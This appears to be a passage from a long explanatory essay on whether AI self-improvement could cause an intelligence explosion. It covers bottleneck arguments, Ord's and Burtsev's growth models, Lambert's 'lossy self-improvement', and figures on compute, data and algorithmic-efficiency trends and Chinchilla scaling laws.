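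The point about bottlenecks has lasted better. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. If AI can speed up only 95 per cent of the work in a project, the project can go at most 20 times faster, even if that 95 per cent becomes instantaneous. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the other 5 per cent could include taste, creativity or bureaucracy. It also gives a counterexample, in which Indian drug companies in the 1990s avoided the bottlenecks of Western firms by inventing much cheaper ways to make drugs. AI might likewise reorganise research to remove the slow steps, though this took the Indian companies years.

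### A growth assumption in need of defence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but he disputes that their intelligence would then keep growing at a high or rising rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that a short period of fast growth is not enough. For example, a well-known hyperbolic model predicted in 1960 that the human population would become infinite by 2026.

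Unlike Good, Chalmers tried to defend the growth assumption, which he stated as a proportionality thesis about intelligence and design ability. He argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* raises two objections to this example. First, the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that large returns would persist through many generations of machines. Second, intelligence is different from design ability, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right, so the example gives Chalmers's premise almost no support.

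The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a fuller argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his model, the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom supposed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so recalcitrance would fall as capacity rose. Once the AI itself supplies the design effort, growth becomes hyperbolic, and in his example intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months.

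Thorstad answers with the Moore's law figures, which show that effort was far from constant. He is right about the history, but the correction changes little for chips alone. Bostrom's assumptions give a growth exponent of 2 when effort rises in proportion to capacity. A β of 0.2 lowers the exponent to 1.8, still well above 1.

His case therefore depends more on another objection, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement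 from current ML*, an online discussion post, draws a similar conclusion from scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. It infers that Yudkowsky's k is below 1 for models that improve only by getting bigger.

The models in the previous section avoid much of this objection because they count AI researchers instead of measuring intelligence. Forethought's models, published after Thorstad's paper, also include diminishing returns explicitly, so they supply the kind of argument he found missing in Good and Chalmers. But they don't show that acceleration would last as long as he requires. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a run that starts from the median r speeds up only briefly.

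Thorstad argues that AI researchers would still face diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. Machines could hold more knowledge than people, which would remove one cause of falling productivity, but they would still be fishing in the same pond. He adds that physical limits will also slow progress. For example, transistors in recent chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet applies here too, since we can't infer from the existence of a limit how far AI could go before reaching it.

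### Research that has to wait for the world

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly because people and organisations take time to adopt it. Most of that argument concerns AI's effects. They write in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that the thesis holds even if AI can improve its own capabilities.

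Part of the argument concerns the speed of AI research. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes a chain from inventions, such as new training methods, to products, then to people using them, and then to changes in organisations and laws. Later steps depend on earlier ones, but inventors also need to learn from the later steps. On this view, a laboratory couldn't run through many generations of AI in isolation. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two causes of delay, using self-driving cars and travel-booking agents as examples: developers must wait for a system to fail in real conditions before they can learn from its failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that he and Kapoor did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to these patterns.

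This argument is strong for cars but weaker for AI research. A laboratory can test on its own computers whether a new method makes training cheaper, and its researchers can be the first users of a coding agent. Technologik, though generally sceptical of a sudden explosion, thinks current systems are especially strong where feedback is plentiful and clear, and that this could still bring "extremely fast progress". It is less sure that they can create new basic approaches, and it expects returns to diminish within any one approach.

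In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They then helped test whether agents could also do research that has no fixed score to improve. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

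Both agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They responded to criticism from AI reviewers by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

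Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and developers have since released stronger models. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) found a similar pattern in five papers by autonomous agents. Two newer models reviewed the papers and gave them good marks for correctness but much lower marks for novelty. They placed most of the papers at or near workshop level, below the level of a main conference. These results suggest that research judgement has been a bottleneck. Better models could remove that bottleneck, but they would still have to wait for results wherever research depends on real-world use.

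None of these arguments rules out fast progress while inputs keep growing. Chip density rose by 35 per cent a year for four decades while research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year, even though ideas were getting harder to find throughout. Chollet accepts that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, and Technologik expects the time needed for a given gain in AI capability to keep falling. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, says self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. People who hold this view can accept that AI progress might even speed up sharply, as long as growing inputs from outside the self-improvement loop are driving it.

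## The view that progress speeds up for a while and then levels off

A third group expects AI to speed up its own development for a time, even without growing inputs from outside. In their view, some part of the process eventually can't go any faster, and progress then continues at a steadier rate or flattens out. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out much of the mathematics behind this view in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026).

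### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential is always singular. Ord shows that this is only because the equation uses a power of A. He replaces the power with a general function f(A) and works out how long A takes to reach infinity. When A grows at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

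t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the total is 1. But now take

dA/dt = kA log A

Here the total is infinite, so A never reaches infinity. Growth is still super-exponential, because A's percentage growth rate, k log A, keeps rising. That rate doubles each time A is squared. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A is a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^(kt).

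Suppose growth starts at 10 per cent a year, with k at 0.1 and A at about 2.7. A reaches 5.6 times its starting value after 10 years, about 600 times after 20 and about 190 million times after 30. A plain exponential would multiply it by 20 in 30 years, and the curve with p = 2 would reach infinity after 10 years.

Such an equation could arise if A counts AI researchers and each one contributes slightly more when there are more of them to learn from. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred it in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. This is a weak reason, because a double exponential also passes every finite limit, just later. Only a narrow range of equations gives double-exponential growth. Raising A to the power 1.001 is enough to make growth reach infinity in a finite time, and a little duplicated work could make it slower than exponential. Ord would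 have treated the case as a footnote if he had not gone on to consider how long each improvement takes.

### Rounds that take time

In a differential equation, each gain contributes to the next one instantly. But developers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help with its successor. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps that far apart. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

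Ord calls the time for one round of the self-improvement loop the generation time. If it never changes and each round adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five rounds. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A would reach infinity by the end of the first round. With rounds, A is finite after each one, and only finitely many rounds fit before any date. So no gain per round, however large, can produce singular growth if the rounds have a fixed length, or if they get shorter but never fall below some minimum.

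Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds of self-improvement before some finite date. By Ord's theorem, growth is singular exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and their gains add up without limit. If the rounds take infinite time in total, growth isn't singular, however large the gains are.

Rounds of self-improvement can shrink towards zero length and still take an unlimited amount of time in total. This happens if the nth round lasts 1/n years, whereas rounds lasting 1/2^n years add up to one year.

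| Round | Length with 1/2^n | Time elapsed | Length with 1/n | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 23 days | 11.3 months | 3 months | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 8.6 hours | almost 1 year | 5 weeks | 2.9 years |
| 20 | 30 seconds | almost 1 year | 18 days | 3.6 years |

If the nth round of improvement takes 1/2^n years, infinitely many rounds fit into exactly one year. If each round adds just 1 to A, then A goes to infinity by the end of that year, so growth is singular. If the nth round instead takes 1/n years, the total time has no finite limit. It takes 12,367 of these rounds to fill ten years and about 270 million to fill twenty, but only a finite number finish before any given date.

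This matters for the old argument that faster computers would design still faster ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that endless generations can fit into a finite time even if speed less than doubles with each one, but that a steady increase is not enough. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first, and the total time is infinite. If it works n² times as fast, all the rounds together take only 1.64 times as long as the first.

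However, singular growth can start out far slower than non-singular growth. Ord compares two extreme processes. In one, the nth round lasts 1/n years and each round multiplies A by 2^A. This growth is not singular, yet four rounds, or about two years, turn 1 into a number with 620 digits. In the other, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. After four rounds A has risen from 1 to about 3.1, but this growth is singular and reaches infinity after about a century. The theorem classifies curves by where they end up, so it is little help in predicting how much could change in the next two years.

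### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can already take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. But if the model stays the same, such changes soon stop helping. Better methods for pretraining, the long first stage of training, take months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. In Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the chip-production loop has the longest delays because it depends on building new factories.

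Thinking faster doesn't necessarily shorten a round of self-improvement. *beliefs and position mid 2026*, an online post, estimates that language models generate text about 100 times as fast as humans, but argues that they acquire deep skills only at the pace of model releases, which is weeks to months. According to the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one quicker, and checking new systems may take more resources.

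If generation times have a minimum, progress probably goes through four phases. While people do the research, A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises and progress is super-exponential. Once generations are as short as they can be, A grows exponentially again, at machine speed. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

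Suppose each round doubles A and takes human researchers a year. AI cuts the next three rounds to six months, three months and six weeks, and every later one to the minimum of a month. Those three rounds multiply A by 8 in ten and a half months. After that, A doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. If the ceiling on A is high enough, a million-fold improvement takes a little over two years, compared with 20 at the human pace, and 17 of its 20 doublings come after growth has stopped accelerating.

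The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence. Ord says progress could first run into the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks or gaps in the training data. It could stall even sooner because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

A second model reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a delay equation, in which research productivity now depends on how capable AI was one development cycle ago. He defines a reproduction number:

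R_AI = χa/σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and integration, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R_AI is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from cycle to cycle. More researchers and chips speed up this growth, but its rate can't exceed ln(R_AI) divided by the length of the cycle. With an R_AI of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can double at most once every six months, however large the research budget.

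As current methods approach their limits, σ rises and R_AI falls. Burtsev measures progress on a scale x that runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach, and sets σ to 2/(1 − x) in his reference case. If χa stayed at 4, R_AI would fall from 2 today to 1 at x = 0.5 and 0.4 at x = 0.8. Self-amplification can therefore be strong but temporary. A major scientific advance could raise the limit and start another burst.

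### What a rising growth rate does and doesn't show

Ord warns that accelerating growth does not show that a singularity is coming. If monthly growth were 10 per cent, then 20, then 30, and kept rising this way for a year, a measure of AI would multiply by about 310, but it would never become infinite, however long the pattern continued. Whether growth is singular depends on every later round, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, though an elasticity above 1 is some evidence for one. Ord suggests also tracking how far and how quickly generation times are falling, and perhaps requiring leading laboratories to report them.

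Ord also warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the human pace would happen every year. Exponential growth would remain exponential, but people would have a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he didn't rule one out.

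### Growth spurts

Acceleration can also end because AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training depends on two processes whose computing costs add up, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Overall efficiency is then given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If two processes each cost 50 and AI makes only the second 100 times cheaper, the cost of the second falls to 0.5 and the total falls from 100 to 50.5, so overall efficiency only about doubles.

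| Second process cheaper by | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Second process's share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 times | 75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 50.05 | 2.00 | 0.1% |

The last column is also an elasticity. When the second process accounts for half the cost, making it 1 per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. Once it accounts for 1 per cent of the cost, the same improvement adds only 0.01 per cent. The feedback from better algorithms to better AI is proportional to this elasticity, so it becomes about 50 times weaker.

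Chollet's project in which AI can speed up 95 per cent of the work has a limit for the same reason. But a growth spurt can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at the start. Measuring the loop at that point would correctly show that progress was accelerating, but not that the acceleration would continue.

A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves is already near its limit. For example, if the low-level routines that run calculations on a chip are 50 per cent efficient, nobody can make them more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures. Other algorithms have improved by several factors of ten and may have much further to go. A stalled spurt could also resume if AI began to improve the part that was limiting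 progress.

### Narrow and broad capability

The abilities AI needs to improve algorithms may not be the ones that matter most elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which is useful for AI research, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into self-improvement, so a system that gets better at improving algorithms can find more improvements even if it gets no better at running a business or caring for patients.

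Narrow capability could grow much faster than broad capability because a computer can check many improvements to an algorithm and supply as many new practice problems as developers want. Broad capability may depend on data about the world, which better algorithms don't provide. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises broad capability by 20 per cent, the next by 10 per cent, the next by 5 per cent, and so on. Broad capability would then never rise by more than about 46 per cent, however efficient the algorithms became. Ord similarly worries that even unlimited effective compute might not help today's methods much in fields with no clear procedure for rating results.

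Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A laboratory run by AI could raise its benchmark scores quickly without an equal gain in what the benchmarks are meant to measure.

The two kinds of capability are harder to separate in practice. Mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, so Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration would affect the economy, though very unevenly. A narrow system might also discover how models can learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning after release, and broad capability could then catch up quickly.

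AI research needs some of the skills that are hard to check. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for their research papers but showed poor judgement about what to pursue. If that weakness persisted, the loop would mostly produce small improvements to existing methods, and even narrow progress would slow once those ran out.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects in March 2026, expected AI to bring a year or more of rapid progress without a lasting take-off. In his view, an explosion requires a loop that is closed, yields bigger improvements each time and never loses efficiency. He thinks friction will break all three assumptions, so he calls the process "lossy self-improvement".

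One source of friction is that AI works best when it has a single score to improve. An agent can run experiments all day to reduce a model's error on a test, but a model with a lower error is not necessarily more useful. The best researchers combine many ideas and balance many measures at once. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, researchers had great hopes for software that would design models automatically, but it never changed his job.

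Lambert thinks the biggest problem is that using many agents in parallel has limits. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. AI could assign the tasks instead, but he expects it to run into the same problem. People will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

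Lambert writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts almost flat, steepens until its midpoint and then levels off. Larger models brought one such burst of progress in 2023, and reasoning models brought another by 2025. He expected AI-assisted development to bring the next burst, and the overall trend to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

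The frictions Lambert describes are plausible, but he doesn't measure them. In Jones's equation, duplicated work lowers λ, but growth still accelerates if λ stays above β. Lambert's argument gives a reason to expect less from a large AI workforce than its size suggests, but it doesn't show that the return to research effort is below 1.

### Replies from the other two camps

People who expect an explosion can answer that the absence of an infinity changes little, since none of them predicted a real one. Forethought's example of AI systems that write research papers supports them. In the version where each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the chips can run infinitely many systems after eight months. If improvements instead take effect only at the end of each month, one system becomes about 7 after four months, 1,000 after eight and 1.8 million after ten. Monthly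 updates therefore remove the infinity but delay the explosion by only a few months.

This example also shows a weak point in Ord's four phases. The number of systems grows faster than exponentially even though the rounds never get shorter, because each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord's machine-speed exponential assumes a constant percentage gain, which he finds plausible but does not derive, and he accepts that other patterns are possible. With rounds of fixed length, a constant gain requires a growth exponent of exactly 1, and any other value would make the percentage gain rise or fall over time. The minimum generation time rules out singular growth, but a long, steady exponential also requires constant percentage gains.

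Another reply, from Forethought, is that if the software loop stalls, the chip loops could still help to sustain an explosion. Burtsev adds that laboratories learn from one another. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each also gains 0.6 from the other's advances, neither can sustain amplification alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. These loops could prolong or restart a spurt, but they would be slower where they depend on new chips or factories, which fits Ord's argument that the slow steps eventually set the pace.

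People who emphasise diminishing returns doubt that the acceleration will begin at all, because the gain from each round may shrink as rounds get shorter. If AI halves both the length of a round and the gain from it, the growth rate hardly changes. Lambert's frictions could have this effect. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

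Even with diminishing returns, progress could speed up temporarily, because the sudden arrival of a large AI workforce would make it jump. A growth spurt requires feedback strong enough to accelerate progress, but only for as long as AI is improving a part of the system that still accounts for much of the cost.

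## Growth in parameters, data and compute, and how much capability it buys

To tell whether AI is speeding up its own development, researchers need to know how much progress the ordinary inputs would bring without AI's help. Companies have increased compute, data, money and staff exponentially for years, but it is harder to measure how much each increase improves capability.

### How fast the inputs are growing

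Most public figures on these inputs come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, chips and companies. The table shows Epoch's recent figures for growth in each input, and a range for staff that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5× | 5 months | since 2020 |
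| Cost of training such a model | 3.5× | 7 months | current trend |
| World's stock of AI computing capacity | 3.3× | 7 months | since 2022 |
| New AI computing capacity sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | since 2023 |
| Total staff at leading laboratories | 2–3× | 8–12 months | 2023–2025 |

Training compute has the longest record. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the yearly growth rate at 4 to 6 times. Cunningham and colleagues cite 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, but warn that data after 2024 are scarce. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations. In February 2026, Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that capabilities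 had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A rate of about fivefold a year therefore describes the years up to 2024 better than it describes the present.

The compute needed to train a model, measured in calculations, is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. A laboratory can use its compute for a bigger model, more data or both.

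Parameter counts are now the least informative of the three inputs. OpenAI declined to publish the size of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety, and the other leading closed laboratories rarely disclose the sizes of their models, so the latest counts come from developers who release their models openly. Published counts have grown slowly since 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had little more than a year earlier. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion in 2024 and used all of them for every token. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 from February 2026 has 397 billion but uses only 17 billion for any one token, so either number could be called its size.

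Training data grew faster. GPT-2's main source in 2019, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, came to about 9 billion tokens, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's site. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which works out to growth of about 4.4 times a year. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Developers now add synthetic text, written by other models, and practice tasks with automatic checks, so a token count describes the data less and less well.

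The world's stock of AI chips passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that this stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but sales growth has slowed. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each year grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT came out, and only about 2.5-fold a year after that. The stock cannot grow faster than the additions to it for long, so its growth rate should fall towards 2.5-fold a year. This seems to be happening, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports 2.6-fold growth over a recent one-year period.

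The leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, an Epoch AI article, predicts that this will become harder within a few years, once the top laboratories hold much more of the total. Keeping up that pace would then require chip production to speed up, and companies already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI.

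Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute. If a training run costs 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute, the run gets 5.2 times the compute, which is close to the observed fivefold growth. Developers also train for longer. Epoch AI found that frontier runs had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027.

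Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending has grown fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that in June 2026 five of the largest builders of data centres were on course to invest more than their operations brought in. Spending can outgrow income only temporarily, while investors or lenders cover the difference.

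The staff figures include employees in sales and administration, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. Still, a laboratory that doubles or triples its staff each year should make faster progress even without help from AI.

### How fast better methods save compute

Researchers disagree widely about how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows, partly because they measure different things.

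*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to how well more than 200 language models predicted text. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker produced another estimate in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks instead of text prediction. Anson Ho's 2026 essay gives a best guess for all training, including the later stages in which models learn to reason. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) looked for the least compute any model had needed to match a given score. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimated the savings with data and model size held fixed.

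| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Same data and model size | 1.6× | |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3–3.5× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, by benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
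| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | |

Whitfill and colleagues' estimate has two central figures because Cunningham and colleagues cite it as 3.5 and Epoch AI cites it as 3. Several other estimates also fall between 3 and 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them, including a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because another of the three is based on the falling price of using open models rather than the compute needed to train them.

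Catching up is also easier than leading. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Such estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so Scher's figures overstate how much easier the next advance becomes.

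The statistics are fragile too. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency grew fivefold every month, it would grow 244-million-fold in a year. Researchers avoid such absurd results by assuming a smooth trend, but their estimates then depend on that assumption. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill argued that this could have distorted the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

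Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain tenfold yearly gains. DeepSeek-V3 came out in late 2024, almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs are too similar for that to be plausible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, found in experiments that some methods save more compute at larger scales. This is one possible explanation for the tenfold figure, and it would mean that part of the measured gain depends on continued growth in compute. It would also help explain why the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell only 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

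Another explanation is better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data matter far more than most changes to model design. He thinks few recent changes to algorithms had a massive effect, except reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and an intermediate stage of training, and both of these depend on their data sets. Laboratories have replaced raw web pages with filtered, rewritten and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they now spend billions of dollars on data.

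Microsoft's Phi models, which rely heavily on synthetic text, illustrate his point. Microsoft trained Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives it a score of 131 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, scores 129 but used about 45 times as much training compute. However, this comparison omits the compute for the larger models that generated Phi-4's synthetic text. Training data aimed at benchmark-style questions may also raise scores more than it raises general ability.

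*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested Millidge's claim more directly, by training model designs from 2019 to 2025 on data sets from the same years. Most of the improvement came from the newer data. The article calls it a "naive interpretation" to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. The newer data sets were far larger as well as better filtered, so the experiment's "data progress" includes the effect of quantity.

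If Millidge is right, a self-improvement loop would have to produce better data as well as better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text may give only a one-time boost, but that AI might help produce later training material, such as practice tasks with automatic checks. So Millidge's argument does not rule out a strong loop, but it implies that an AI that was good only at designing algorithms would contribute much less than the efficiency figures suggest.

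### How much better prediction a hundredfold increase buys

The best-known formula for what compute buys comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to data and are unrelated to the A, α and β of the growth models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the amount of training data grows.

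The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded the constants too much. Their corrected fit is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

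Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the corrected formula's results for those values, and for both values multiplied by 10 and by 100.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
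| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10^27 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers loss by 4.4 per cent, and the second lowers it by another 2 per cent. The starting loss of 1.974 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens. The first increase reduces that number to 6.6, and no model could reduce it below 6.2. With the original constants, the first increase would lower loss by 6 per cent, from 1.921 to 1.806.

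The same increase looks larger as a share of the avoidable loss (the part above E), which falls by 56 per cent, from 0.157 to 0.069. However, nobody knows E precisely. The original and corrected values differ by 0.12, almost as much as Chinchilla's entire avoidable loss. All three rows also lie well outside the range of the data used to fit the formula, which came from models with up to about 16 billion parameters.

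### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord uses scaling laws to argue that AI has poor returns to scale. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he discusses charts from a 2020 OpenAI paper that show loss falling in a straight line as compute, data and parameters grow. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along the compute axis takes more compute than the last. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, and halving it again takes another factor of a million. This follows from a curve on which loss falls with compute to the power 0.05, because 2^(1/0.05) is 2^20, or about a million.

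In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, avoidable loss halves with about 50 times as much compute if parameters and data grow together. The figures differ because the 2020 curve has no floor and so treats all loss as avoidable. With Chinchilla's floor of 1.82, no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 1.97. Ord's figure of a million therefore comes from one fitted curve and doesn't show how much compute it would take to halve an AI's mistakes.

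Ord's main point holds with either formula, since each further step takes a multiple of the previous compute. He adds that better algorithms do not change this. If they cut the compute for every step by a factor of three, each step still needs the same multiple of the compute used for the one before. On this reading, steady progress shows that companies have been able to pay exponentially rising costs.

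But a small change in loss can bring a large change in what a model can do. Most tokens are either easy or unpredictable, and the few that depend on correct reasoning have little effect on the average loss. A model that usually gets the last step of a proof right may have almost the same loss as one that usually gets it wrong. The formula therefore shows diminishing returns in text prediction, but capability has to be measured separately.

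### What has changed since 2022

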